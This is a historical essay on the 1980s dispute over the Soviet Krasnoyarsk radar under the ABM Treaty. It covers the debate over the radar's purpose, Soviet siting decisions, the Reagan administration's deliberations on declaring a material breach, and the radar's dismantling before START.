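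The argument that the radar was meant for battle management started from its location. A radar that directs a defence has to detect warheads as they approach their targets, and this one was fairly close to missile fields, which were important targets. Experts told Gertz that with fast computers it could coordinate attacks on warheads heading for missile fields further south-west. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, argued that radars of this kind "constitute the foundation for any system of territorial defense", so someone planning a breakout would start with them.

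The CIA was more doubtful. *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* (Kaplan, 1985) describes a classified 1984 CIA report that gave three reasons for concluding that this was not an ABM radar.

The first argument, that the radar faced the wrong way to track American intercontinental missiles, is weaker than it sounds. Podvig gives a field of view of about 110 degrees for radars of this type, so one centred on 40 degrees would cover from slightly west of north to slightly south of east. A missile flying from the silos of North Dakota towards the site would arrive from about 10 degrees east of north, well off centre but inside the field.

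The second reason, a strong one, was the radar's frequency. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere strip electrons from the air, and these electrons absorb radio waves. The absorption, measured in decibels, grows roughly with the square of the wavelength. The Krasnoyarsk radar's wavelength was 15 to 20 times that of the Dog House and Cat House radars at Moscow, so the same cloud would weaken its signal by roughly 225 to 400 times as many decibels. A radar that has to work during a nuclear attack should not have this weakness.

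Long waves also make for a blurred picture. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly

wavelength ÷ width of the antenna.

An antenna 80 metres wide operating at a wavelength of 1.75 metres has a beam about 0.022 radians wide, or some 22 kilometres at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. Podvig's figures for the Pushkino radar, a 16-metre antenna and a wavelength of about one centimetre, give a beam about 600 metres wide at the same distance. Operators can locate a target much more precisely than the width of the beam, but the ratio between the two radars remains about 35 to one.

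Third, the radar had only one face, so a warhead that flew past it would have left its view. The Pushkino radar had four faces and could cover every direction.

These arguments show that the radar would have been poor at guiding interceptors by itself. They are less effective against a more modest claim that Lawrence Gershwin, the CIA's senior analyst of strategic weapons, made at a congressional hearing in June 1985. He said the radar could pass its tracking data "to feed an ABM system", in which other radars would direct the interceptors. Moscow's defence already worked in stages like this. The antenna's tilt is also weak evidence against this role, because 20 degrees is close to the 25 degrees of the Moscow battle-management radars. But Gershwin added that the radar's capability did not necessarily mean that the Soviet Union intended to have a nationwide defence.

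In a written answer to Senator William Proxmire after that hearing, Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, confirmed that the analysts disagreed. As Gordon reported, Gates said that such radars seemed less suitable for battle management "to some analysts than to other analysts". They were large and fixed, an enemy could attack them directly, and the effects of nuclear explosions might blind them. The CIA had affirmed that the radar violated the treaty, so its doubts about battle management did not weaken the charge that the compliance reports actually made.

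The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record a White House discussion in the summer of 1988, five years after the radar's discovery, in which officials still disagreed about it. William Webster, the director of central intelligence, told Reagan that the radar was "certainly" not for space tracking and that it provided early warning, but that the intelligence agencies differed over whether it could serve for battle management. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, argued that the only military purpose for such a radar in that location would break the treaty. General Robert Herres, speaking for the military chiefs, was less worried. He said that nobody could know the radar's characteristics until it was switched on, and that one radar added little to what the Soviet Union could already do if it wanted to break out of the treaty.

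Carlucci's argument needs a premise that turned out to be wrong, namely that the Soviet military chose the site for military reasons.

### The six lost minutes

The most precise argument that the radar had a sinister purpose concerned warning time. According to Gertz, the secret compliance report said that a radar on the north-eastern border, where the treaty allowed one, would have given six more minutes of notice. The argument was that the Soviet Union would not have given up those six minutes if it had wanted the radar for warning.

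The figure can be checked roughly. A long-range warhead travels at about 7 kilometres per second, so in six minutes it covers

7 × 360 = 2,520 kilometres.

The Bering Strait, at the country's north-eastern tip, is about 4,600 kilometres from the radar's coordinates as Podvig lists them, and a warhead would take about 11 minutes to cover that distance. The Arctic coast around and to the east of the Lena delta is about 2,200 to 2,600 kilometres from the site, which a warhead would cover in five to six minutes. Six minutes is therefore about right for a radar on the Arctic coast but too low for one at the Bering Strait. This is only a rough test, because the actual gain in warning time would also depend on when the missile rose above each radar's horizon and where it was launched, since a radar on the border gains nothing from seeing beyond the launch point.

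The six-minute loss of warning time was probably real, and it mattered. Podvig estimates that a submarine's missile takes 17 to 22 minutes to reach Moscow, so the loss would use up between a quarter and a third of the flight. It doesn't follow that the radar was not for warning. According to the secret report, as Gertz quotes it, Ellis told the Soviet side that the radar filled an obvious gap in early-warning coverage, and it is hard to see how the same report could rule out early warning as the radar's purpose. The lost minutes show that the Soviet Union accepted a worse warning radar than it could have had. Concluding that the radar was for battle management would require ruling out the possibility that the better site was too expensive.

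### The CIA's explanation of the site

By the middle of 1986, CIA analysts had concluded that the Krasnoyarsk radar's primary mission was to detect and track ballistic missiles. Smith reprints the summary of their 19 June memorandum in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*. The memorandum's title describes the radar as "closing the final gap" in Soviet early-warning coverage.

The analysts believed that the Soviets chose the general area to close the gap and to predict more accurately where warheads would land. A radar further inland tracks a warhead later in its flight, when there is less of the flight left to predict, but it also gives a later warning. The analysts thought that the inland location would reduce the radar's tracking time somewhat, but that it would still track warheads for about as long as the other Soviet early-warning radars did. They believed that the Soviets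 chose the exact spot based on the practical needs of building and maintaining the radar and the cost of construction and operation.

Better prediction of impact points would help a government decide how to respond to an attack, and it would be just as useful for missile defence. People who believed the radar was for battle management might have seen it as support, but the published summary does not mention missile defence.

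According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), the memorandum stayed secret until 2000, but the public learned the gist much earlier. In May 1985, intelligence officials told Kaplan that the radar was most likely for early warning, particularly of missiles from Trident submarines in the northern Pacific. They said the Soviet Union had probably built it so far inland because frozen tundra nearer the coast would have made it very hard to maintain. They added that this did not excuse the violation.

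The memorandum is informed inference. The analysts had photographs, the pattern of coverage and other material that the censors removed, but the released summary cites no Soviet document about the decision. The memorandum is persuasive because Soviet insiders later gave much the same explanation.

### The visit of September 1987

In early September 1987 a group of Americans walked through the radar's buildings. Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who wanted to open up secret military sites, had arranged the trip. According to Hoffman, the permission was a surprising change, because the Communist Party's Central Committee had turned down Velikhov's proposal in February to show Americans a laser test site.

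The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reports that three Democratic congressmen, Thomas Downey of New York, Bob Carr of Michigan and Jim Moody of Wisconsin, visited the radar. They went with journalists, four congressional staff members, including Anthony Battista, an electronics expert from the House Armed Services Committee, and two scientists (a seismologist and the chief scientist of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group). In four hours the visitors saw several floors of the receiver building and two floors of the transmitter. They took about 1,000 photographs and more than two hours of video, and brought back samples of the concrete. An amazed Pentagon official told Time's *And I'll Show You Mine* that the United States would never allow such a visit.

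The delegation found that the radar was shoddily built, was at least two years from completion, and had no walls reinforced to withstand a nuclear blast. Downey said an American inspector would have condemned the building. They concluded that the radar was unlikely ever to be usable in a missile defence and did not violate the treaty "at this time".

The visitors' last conclusion, that the radar was not yet a violation, is odd, since four months earlier the House had voted without dissent that it was. It makes sense only as the legal argument that an unfinished radar has not yet been "deployed". But the visitors had learned nothing to suggest that the radar was on the border or faced outward. The State Department replied that it saw no reason to change its finding and warned against drawing conclusions from a single visit that the Soviet government had arranged for publicity.

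The visit was more informative about battle management. A warning radar has done most of its work once it has raised the alarm, but a battle-management radar has to keep working while warheads explode around it, so thin walls are evidence against battle management. The Christian Science Monitor's *Radar enigma* objected that Soviet equipment was often crude and still worked, and that if the Soviet Union struck first, even a marginal radar and marginal interceptors might cope with the few American missiles that were left. This is possible, but if bad concrete, the wrong frequency and a single face don't count against the battle-management theory, it is very hard to test. Battista, whom the same article described as the most knowledgeable of the visitors, thought that the radar was most likely for early warning and would not be very good at it.

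The visitors could see how thick the walls were and how far construction had progressed. They could learn less about Soviet intentions on a four-hour tour, especially as their hosts insisted throughout that the radar was for tracking satellites. The Americans had already learned more from the 1983 photographs about whether the radar broke the treaty.

### How the Soviet Union chose the site

Drawing on Russian military writers, Podvig later found that the Soviet government approved a plan for its next generation of early-warning radars in September 1979, including one at a new site near Krasnoyarsk and others at Sary-Shagan and Mishelevka. This is better evidence of the Krasnoyarsk radar's purpose than any photograph, because it shows that the radar was part of an early-warning programme four years before the Americans saw it.

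Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two Soviet experts who had key roles in arms control talks, described the choice of site in their book *The Big Five*, published in English in 1995. Michael Krepon, an American arms control specialist, summarises their account in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). Building at a site the treaty permitted, such as Norilsk in the far north, meant working in brutal weather without the necessary infrastructure. Building near Krasnoyarsk was far easier, and Soviet officials could publicly justify the radar as a space-tracking station, which was partly true. After much internal debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff settled the matter in favour of Krasnoyarsk. Savel'yev and Detinov say that the "economic rationale proved the determining factor" and that nobody imagined the political trouble that would follow.

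Former officials have reasons to say that their government was saving money rather than preparing for nuclear war. But their account doesn't flatter the government, since they say the defence ministry chose a site it knew posed a treaty problem and adopted a cover story. Their account also agrees with what the CIA concluded from outside in 1986, when neither side could have copied the other.

The violation gained the Soviet Union rather little. Podvig points out that the only American missiles able to use the north-eastern gap were the C-4 missiles on Trident submarines in the Pacific. These could not destroy hardened targets such as missile silos, so they were an unlikely choice for a disarming first strike. *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, a Los Angeles Times editorial published after the visit, said that two smaller radars elsewhere could have closed the gap without breaking the treaty. The treaty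 lapsed in 2002, and *Early warning*, a list of Russian radars, shows a newer type of early-warning radar operating in the same area, at Yeniseysk. This suggests that the area is practical for a warning radar if no treaty forbids it, though it is not evidence of anyone's motives in 1979.

### Katayev's note and the private admissions

While Soviet diplomats were still claiming that the radar was for tracking objects in space, at least one official was telling his superiors that the Americans were right. Vitaly Katayev, of the Central Committee's defence department, prepared reference papers for the leadership. Gates repeated the charge about the radar in a speech in San Francisco in November 1986, and on 24 December Katayev wrote a note going through the speech point by point.

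The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published a translated extract in which Katayev says that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faces the country's interior to cover missile threats from the north-east. He adds, without comment, that the Soviet side had given the Americans numerous explanations about the control of space, which the Americans were disputing.

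Katayev's paper is the best single document on the Soviet side. He was writing in secret for people on his own side, almost three years before the public admission, so he had nothing to gain from conceding the violation. He gives both the violation and the radar's purpose in one sentence, since a radar covering a "missile-threat direction" is a warning radar. The extract does not mention missile defence, which is some evidence against the battle-management theory. That evidence is weak, because an official in one department might not have known of such a plan or might have left it out.

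Other admissions reached the Americans by word of mouth. In the Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions* (1987), a senator read out a statement that he had persuaded the CIA to declassify that day, 26 March. According to the statement, Soviet officials had indicated over several years that the radar was a violation, and the Soviet side had also admitted that the Pechora radar was for early warning. The senator then called the two radars identical, an overstatement since the Pechora transmitter was 50 percent taller, and announced that the Soviet Union had admitted to violating the treaty. The statement did not name the officials or indicate whether they spoke for their government. Remarks like these show that some people in Moscow knew the radar was a violation, but they do not bind a state.

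The hints became plainer in 1988. Carlucci told the White House meeting that an American official had asked the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, who had been so dumb as to build the radar there. Yazov answered that it had not happened on his watch. In August Viktor Karpov, who ran arms control at the Soviet foreign ministry, had lunch alone with the head of the American arms control agency. According to a message in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Karpov said his side recognised that the radar was in the wrong location and was prepared to eliminate everything except its space-tracking functions. He was still keeping to the original Soviet claim that the radar tracked objects in space, which the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly gave up a year later.

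## What did the United States do about the violation, and why was the radar torn down?

Karpov's offer in August 1988 came after five years of American complaints. The American commissioner had raised the radar at eight successive meetings of the Standing Consultative Commission, Reagan had taken it up with the Soviet leader, and the compliance reports had repeated the charge. The Americans wanted the Soviet Union to take the radar down. Soviet officials at first denied that anything needed correcting, and from 1987 they tried to get something in return for a correction.

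### A halt to construction, and a price

In October 1987, a month after the American congressmen toured the buildings, the Soviet government announced that it would stop work there for a year. The halt seems to have been genuine. By the following summer the CIA could see no serious work at the site, and the builders had not repaired damage from the previous year's weather.

Soviet leaders were meanwhile deciding what to ask for. The National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* is a translated memorandum of 21 November 1987, signed by six people, including Shevardnadze, the defence minister Yazov and the head of the KGB. They described a deal Moscow had already proposed, in which both sides would mothball their disputed radars and drop their complaints. The Soviet radar was near Krasnoyarsk, and the American ones were at Thule in Greenland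 and Fylingdales in Britain. As a "last resort", the six suggested dismantling the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

That promise would have been worth much more to Moscow than the radar. In 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defending the United States against missiles, and the treaty stood in the way of deploying whatever the programme produced. But either side could leave the treaty on six months' notice. The officials were offering to give up an unfinished radar in return for a promise not to leave for a decade.

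American officials refused to make concessions to get a violation corrected. A concession would have let the Soviet Union gain from building the radar even after tearing it down.

### The American radars at Thule and Fylingdales

The United States had operated early-warning radars at Thule and Fylingdales since before the ABM Treaty, and in the 1980s it began to replace them with large phased arrays. Karpov raised the Soviet objection with Secretary of State George Shultz in September 1988, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He said that none of the five radars at the two sites in 1972 had been a phased array, and that the new ones had a potential far above the cap of three million. He said the Americans could have built them legally in Connecticut or Washington, but not abroad.

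This objection had some basis in the treaty's text. Greenland and Britain are not American territory, so new early-warning radars there could not satisfy Article VI(b), and none of the exceptions in Agreed Statement F mentions replacing an old radar in a foreign country.

The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* contains a detailed reply that Reagan approved for his negotiators. The reply was that Article VI(b) restricts only radars that a party deploys "in the future", so it did not cover the existing sites, and that neither side had proposed any limit on modernising them. Agreed Statement F did not apply either, under this reading, because putting a new radar on an old site for the same purpose was not a new deployment. The treaty protected the sites as well as the radars that stood on them in 1972. The negotiators could add that the Soviet Union had itself claimed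 the right to replace old warning radars with phased arrays.

The weakest part of the American case was the argument about Agreed Statement F, because the treaty nowhere says that it protects sites. According to the instructions, it gave no explicit permission to modernise these radars but did not need to. The argument from the rule's purpose was better, because the negotiators of 1972 wanted to keep large radars out of the interior, and a radar in Greenland or Britain is thousands of kilometres from any target in the United States. The American reading of an unclear rule was therefore reasonable, though the Soviet one was not absurd. Krasnoyarsk was a much clearer case, since the only defence of it was that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

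The Americans handled the objection rather badly in conversation. Shevardnadze asked whether the Greenland radar was a phased array, and Shultz said he could not describe it. Shevardnadze then offered to drop the complaint if Soviet visitors went to Thule and found no violation. Shultz answered that "what you see is not as important as what we say". He meant, correctly, that the two sides disagreed about the law and not the equipment, but Americans had by then been inside the Soviet radar.

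### Should Reagan declare a material breach?

The treaty required a review every five years, and the third was due by October 1988. On 28 June Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator from Wyoming, sent Reagan a letter with nineteen co-signers, including Bob Dole, John McCain, Dan Quayle and four Democrats. They wanted him to use the review to declare the radar a "material breach", a violation that would let the United States suspend or end the treaty.

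The letter, which Powell attached to his briefing for the president, relied partly on the doubtful theory that the radar was for battle management. The argument most awkward for Reagan came from his own 1985 compliance report, in which he had told Congress that the violation went "to the heart of the ABM Treaty". The senators could fairly ask why he would not now use the legal term for a violation of an essential rule.

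The dispute also came during Vice President Bush's campaign for president. In a note published by the U.S. State Department, two aides told him that some officials feared a fight over the radar at the Republican convention. The aides doubted that voters would follow "lawyerly debates" about violations and material breaches. They thought some people would tell the public that the administration was trying to void the treaty and free SDI from the treaty's limits.

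Reagan's advisers met in the White House Situation Room on 6 July and argued for 43 minutes. Everyone agreed that the radar violated the treaty, but they disagreed about what using a stronger word than "violation" would achieve. The U.S. State Department minutes record Reagan's opening remarks but nothing else he said.

Carlucci, the defence secretary, wanted the government to declare a breach. He said the radar was part of a recurring pattern of construction that had to stop if arms control was to continue, and that if Reagan did not act on this violation, no future president would. He thought the government could declare the breach first and then work out a response with Congress.

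William Burns, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was to lead the delegation to the review, and he wanted to use the threat of declaring a breach as leverage. He asked for instructions to try hard to get the radar removed. He also asked that Reagan declare the breach when Burns came home if the effort failed. He added that the press was already discussing the question, so doing nothing might look weak.

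Edwin Meese, the attorney general, considered the material breach a matter of fact. He said it made no difference that the Soviet Union had stopped building, because a burglar who climbs in through a window and out again has still committed a crime. He recommended declaring the breach while making clear that the United States did not intend to abrogate the treaty. Later in the meeting he suggested deploying SDI in response, which conflicted with his first proposal because the treaty's first article forbade a defence of the whole country. William Graham, the president's science adviser, was more consistent. He said that the treaty held back the United States more than the Soviet Union and that he would be glad to be without it.

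John Whitehead, Shultz's deputy, argued that the existing approach was working. Construction had stopped, and the Soviets had hinted that they would dismantle the radar as part of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), meant to cut both sides' long-range nuclear weapons by about half. He argued that declaring a material breach would signal that the United States meant to leave the ABM Treaty, and he thought the Soviet Union was better placed to benefit if the treaty collapsed.

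Max Kampelman, the chief American negotiator at the nuclear and space talks, called "material breach" magic words that would bring down "the whole house of cards". He asked what had happened in the last few years to justify using them, since every Soviet move after the first American charge had been toward the American position. Nitze said the practical consequences would be "zero". He expected the Soviet Union to delay the matter for years through the dispute procedures of the Vienna Convention, which involved the UN secretary-general and arbitration.

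General Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there could be no material breach until the radar was switched on. He also warned that if the Soviet Union then dismantled it, Moscow would press the United States hard to do the same at Thule and Fylingdales. Shultz, who was travelling in Asia, sent a message calling a declaration of material breach "bad policy and bad politics".

Powell reported in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* that Richard Ellis was also against it. Ellis had argued the American case against the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission, so it would be hard to claim that he took the violation lightly.

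Herres's legal argument was weak because the administration had already told Congress that the unfinished radar was a violation, and waiting until the Soviet Union switched it on would have defeated the purpose of the rule. His military argument, that one radar added little to the Soviet ability to break out of the treaty, was stronger, especially since the Krasnoyarsk radar was at least three years from working.

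The larger problem for Carlucci's side was that a declaration would claim a right that almost none of them wanted to use. Edward Rowny, another arms control adviser, favoured suspending part of the treaty but did not say which part. Only Graham wanted to abandon the whole treaty.

### A declaration with no response behind it

Countries normally declare a material breach when they are about to respond to it. A president who declared one and then did nothing would draw attention to a right that he was afraid to use or saw no reason to use.

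In *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard*, three members of Powell's National Security Council staff predicted the questions that would follow the declaration. Reporters would ask what had triggered the decision, when nothing at the site had changed since construction halted. They would then ask what the United States was going to do, and officials would end up listing the things they did not plan to do. Members of Congress would ask the chairman of the Joint Chiefs for his opinion, and he might have to admit that the chiefs had opposed the declaration and did not consider the radar militarily significant.

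Powell's briefing paper gave further reasons. The United States would keep its legal right to respond, but using it would become politically harder each month. Congress might pass laws to keep the country in the treaty, and Moscow would have less reason to worry about future American accusations.

Carlucci's side replied that waiting had the same effect, because if the administration would not act on a violation this clear, the Soviet Union might conclude that it would never act on any. The three staff members took this danger seriously. They warned that some of their colleagues expected the chance of a declaration to fade with time, so deciding to wait would in practice mean never declaring one. They were right. On 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time to change the charge to a "Material Breach", according to a U.S. State Department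 note.

Reagan had meanwhile ordered the Pentagon to prepare a list of responses. Carlucci sent Powell the results in late 1988 in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci*. The study judged eleven options by thirteen tests, such as cost, military effect and whether the response would give the Soviet Union a reason to comply, and no option passed all thirteen.

The options included deploying fifty more Minuteman III missiles, keeping some nuclear bombers, building a limited missile defence, and refusing to attend a session of the Standing Consultative Commission. The Pentagon had also considered keeping two old Poseidon submarines in service for another year, but dropped the idea because the submarines would run out of fuel in May and September 1989. Carlucci wrote that the options had only limited military value and that the Pentagon would not fund them from existing programmes. He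 called the refusal to conclude new agreements "a most fitting political response" and said that any further step should build on it. In July he had wanted to declare the breach first and find a response afterwards, but his department's study shows that a response would have been hard to find.

The Pentagon study also undercut a legal assumption of the July debate. In his briefing, Powell had told Reagan that he had to declare a material breach before he could go beyond the treaty's limits. The Pentagon cited the *Restatement*, an American reference work on foreign relations law, for the rule that a country may answer a violation with an otherwise unlawful act without declaring a breach. The act must be necessary to end or remedy the violation and not out of proportion to it. It is not necessary if genuine negotiation still offers some promise, so this condition would have been hard to meet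 while Karpov was making new offers. If the Pentagon was right, declaring a material breach would have added little to the American legal position.

### Reagan's decision

In early August Reagan decided not to declare a material breach before or during the review, and left open what he would do afterwards. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 312* he told the delegation to say that the Soviet Union had to dismantle the radar and that even a complete freeze on construction would not be enough. While the radar stood, the United States would not conclude agreements in START or in the parallel Defense and Space talks on missile defence.

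This refusal is usually called linkage, because it made progress on one subject depend on another. Instructions to the START negotiators from after the Moscow summit that spring, now in the Reagan Library, already contained the idea. Reagan's directive made linkage the main American response to the violation and held a declaration of material breach in reserve. Reagan Library (1988) has the public version, a White House statement of 8 August that called on the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar "without further delay and without condition".

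The delegation's instructions also defined dismantling to mean that the Soviet Union would have to demolish the transmitter and receiver buildings and blow up their foundations. Removing the electronics would not be enough. The delegation was to refuse any trade for Thule and Fylingdales.

### The review fails

The review opened in Geneva on 24 August. Burns showed no interest in the offer Karpov made over lunch that day, so Karpov went further and said the Soviet Union might have to take the first step and destroy the radar. In return he wanted a joint statement that both sides were satisfied with the ABM Treaty.

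Three days later Karpov asked that the United States not "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union gave way. But by 30 August, according to a U.S. State Department note, he had told Burns that he had no authority to offer to destroy the radar and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed doing so. He suggested informally that the two countries run the radar together to track objects in deep space. The White House staff decided that Burns should "just say no!" The review ended the next day.

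In its *United States Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States repeated that new strategic agreements were impossible while the radar stood. It added that it could not tolerate the violation indefinitely and would have to consider declaring a material breach.

Edward Ifft, an American diplomat at the Geneva talks, thought a deal might have been possible. In *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, he advised working on a Soviet promise to dismantle the radar and a mildly positive joint statement at the same time, and he found it curious that nobody had tried this. He noticed that some members of the American delegation were "full of undisguised glee" when the review failed.

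But Ifft's conversation with a Soviet negotiator, Yuri Roslyakov, gives reason to doubt that the deal was available. Roslyakov said that Karpov had a formula under which both sides would promise to observe the treaty for some period, which sounds like the earlier demand for a promise not to withdraw. He also called the radar a stupid mistake by people who were now dead. He said that any solution must not humiliate Gorbachev, who was not to blame, and wondered whether it would be better to wait for the next American president.

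### How much of the radar had to go?

In a speech in Krasnoyarsk in September 1988, Gorbachev offered to turn the radar into an international centre for space research. Shevardnadze pressed the idea on Shultz in Washington a few days later. He said that scientists from many countries would decide which equipment to keep, and that the Soviet Union would remove anything that broke the treaty. He asked why anyone would destroy something that science could use.

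Shultz replied that the United States could discuss a plan to dismantle the radar and build a science centre in its place. But if the Soviet Union finished the radar and gave it to scientists, he said, the problem would remain, because the army could take it back.

Nitze and Timbie advised Shultz to judge any settlement by whether it removed the site's ability to give early warning and whether it restored the time the Soviet Union would need to build such a radar, as the negotiators of 1972 had intended. They concluded that both antennas and both buildings had to be torn down, but that the power supply and some support buildings could perhaps stay.

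Karpov offered less over breakfast in New York on 27 September, when he told Burns that Soviet experts wanted to remove only the face of the transmitter, since the receiver was useless for early warning without it. Burns asked how anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union would not quickly put the transmitter back. He thought that restoring the radar should take at least as long as building it from scratch, which would be impossible if the building were left intact. Karpov said that the Soviet Union had spent "perhaps as much as a billion rubles" on the site and wanted to recover what it could, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*.

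Government spokesman Gennady Gerasimov announced in October that the Academy of Sciences would take over the radar, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*. He again asked for similar steps at the American radars in Greenland and Britain, although Shevardnadze had told Shultz that Gorbachev's offer did not depend on them. A West European ambassador in Moscow told the newspaper that the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to make the Russians admit a major violation and the Russians equally determined not to.

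Experts from both countries met in Geneva on 31 October. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* reports that a Soviet expert named Sidorov listed six features that made the radar unsuitable for early warning, including slow data processing, no protection against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and no independent power supply. He estimated that fixing them would take at least three years.

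Most of his list concerned equipment that engineers could add to an unfinished building, so it did not meet the American demand to restore the lost warning time. Another Soviet expert, Kondrat'yev, still denied any violation. Sidorov disputed the battle-management theory, arguing that a radar working at such long wavelengths could not operate among nuclear explosions. This was also one of the CIA's reasons for doubting that it was an ABM radar.

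The compliance report also came up in the September talks, in discussion of the smaller violation at Gomel. Powell told Shevardnadze that the administration had to report to Congress again in December, and that renewed work at Gomel would "turn a small problem into a big one". Shevardnadze assured him that Gomel could come off the agenda quickly. The Americans therefore had a deadline that they had not set and could not easily postpone.

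In a public address in December 1988, Gorbachev used a word that translators rendered as "dismantle." Shultz asked him about it at lunch with Reagan and Bush on Governors Island. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that lunch, Gorbachev confirmed the translation and joked that it was another victory for Shultz. But he also said that he had settled the matter by transferring the radar to the scientists. A few days later, Bush asked whether any of this was new, and White House officials told him that it did not appear to be.

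### The offer without conditions

When Bush took office in January 1989, the United States was still refusing to sign new strategic agreements. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that Gorbachev wrote to him that September, saying the Soviet Union would take the radar down without conditions. The Soviet Union no longer asked for a promise to stay in the ABM Treaty, matching steps at Thule, or a joint statement.

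The Soviet Union made a larger concession in the same month. In Wyoming, Shevardnadze told James Baker, the new secretary of state, that Moscow would no longer make START depend on limits to American missile defences. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty* called that condition probably the most important obstacle to the treaty.

On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that the radar was "an open violation" of the ABM Treaty. He compared it in size to the Egyptian pyramids, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. In the same speech he condemned the decision to send troops into Afghanistan in 1979.

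Shevardnadze also said that the leadership had needed four years to sort out the radar issue. The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Minister Sees End to Warsaw Pact* (1989) took this to mean that Gorbachev's government had needed four years to establish that the radar's location broke the treaty. That is hard to believe, because Katayev had explained the violation in a paper for the leadership in December 1986, and Shevardnadze himself had signed the November 1987 memorandum offering to dismantle the equipment. In September 1988 he had asked Shultz to "imagine" that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty.

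The argument in Moscow about what to do probably took four years to settle, as Karpov's remark about a Kremlin faction suggests. The Los Angeles Times reported that Shevardnadze acknowledged in his speech that the leadership had known of the violation for some time.

American officials saw no evidence of dismantling until May 1990, eight months after Gorbachev's letter. Bush and Gorbachev signed START on 31 July 1991.

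### Why did the Soviet Union give way?

There is good evidence that the Soviet Union tore down the radar because of American pressure. In May 1990, both Soviet and American officials said Moscow was taking it down to clear the way for START. The United States had told the Soviet Union for over a year that there would be no treaty while the radar stood, and two presidents of the same party had kept to this position. This condition gave Gorbachev a reason to remove the radar that he would not otherwise have had.

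But linkage worked only because Gorbachev wanted START. He was trying to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and a Soviet leader who cared less about a new treaty could have kept the radar and accepted the American refusal. Linkage also doesn't explain the timing very well. The American position in September 1988, when Karpov was still trying to save the receiver, was the same a year later.

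The change in the Soviet position on missile defence probably explains more of the timing. Until 1989, Moscow wanted to trade the radar for a promise that would restrain SDI. Once it stopped making START depend on such restraints, it had less reason to keep the radar. This is an inference from two concessions made in the same month, and none of the Soviet documents that Americans have published on the dispute confirms it.

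The radar's low value made it easier to give up. It was years from working, its builders had abandoned it to the weather, and the American missiles it was meant to detect were not suited to a disarming first strike. Still, demolishing it would reopen a gap in Soviet warning coverage and write off the billion rubles that Karpov mentioned. The radar's low value helps explain why Gorbachev could overrule the people who wanted to keep it, but it doesn't explain the timing, because the radar had been worth just as little when Moscow was refusing to tear it down.

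In July 1988, Carlucci had warned that pressure on the Soviet Union would ease unless the United States declared a material breach. Reagan and Bush never did, yet the Soviet Union gave in fourteen months later, which suggests that Shultz and Whitehead had judged the situation better. This does not prove that a declaration would have failed. The United States had continued to threaten one publicly, and Soviet officials may have taken that into account. But a declaration would have made it easier for the Kremlin faction to argue that the Americans wanted to leave the treaty anyway, and that giving up the radar would gain nothing.

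Soviet openness explains the admission better than it explains the demolition. Gorbachev had already promised in September to take the radar down, and he could have done so without saying it was illegal, which is what Karpov had wanted. Shevardnadze chose to admit the violation publicly before the Soviet parliament. Shevardnadze (1989), in *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*, described honesty as one of the values behind the new foreign policy. He was equally blunt about Afghanistan, where no treaty with the United States depended on what he said.

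It also helped that the radar had been planned under Brezhnev. Shevardnadze could admit the violation without blaming Gorbachev, a humiliation that Roslyakov had said Moscow would not accept.

The admission was also useful to Moscow. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*, the Reagan administration had used the radar to argue for SDI, and Shevardnadze no doubt meant to take this argument away. He told the deputies that the Soviet Union had been fighting all those years to preserve the ABM Treaty, and it was hard to ask the Americans to respect it while the radar was still standing.

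## Did the other charges in the 1980s reports hold up?

Shevardnadze's admission confirmed the best-known charge in the compliance reports, but only some of the other charges held up. Later evidence confirmed that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme and strongly supported the charge that it had built a banned missile. But it undermined the claim that the Soviet Union had supplied toxins for use in Southeast Asia. The charge about nuclear tests was already doubtful when the administration was making it.

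### The biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins except in small quantities for peaceful purposes. The rule was clear, but the convention did not provide for inspections. According to the General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament's *Soviet Compliance with Arms Control Commitments*, a Soviet ambassador argued during the negotiations that verification was impossible in practice because it would take a controller in every laboratory.

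In January 1984 the Reagan administration charged, without qualification, that the Soviet Union was maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme. A year later it said that its evidence had grown stronger. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) cited the continued expansion of suspect facilities and reports that the programme might be investigating new classes of agents. The public evidence was weak, because a satellite can show that a laboratory is getting bigger but not whether it is making vaccines or weapons.

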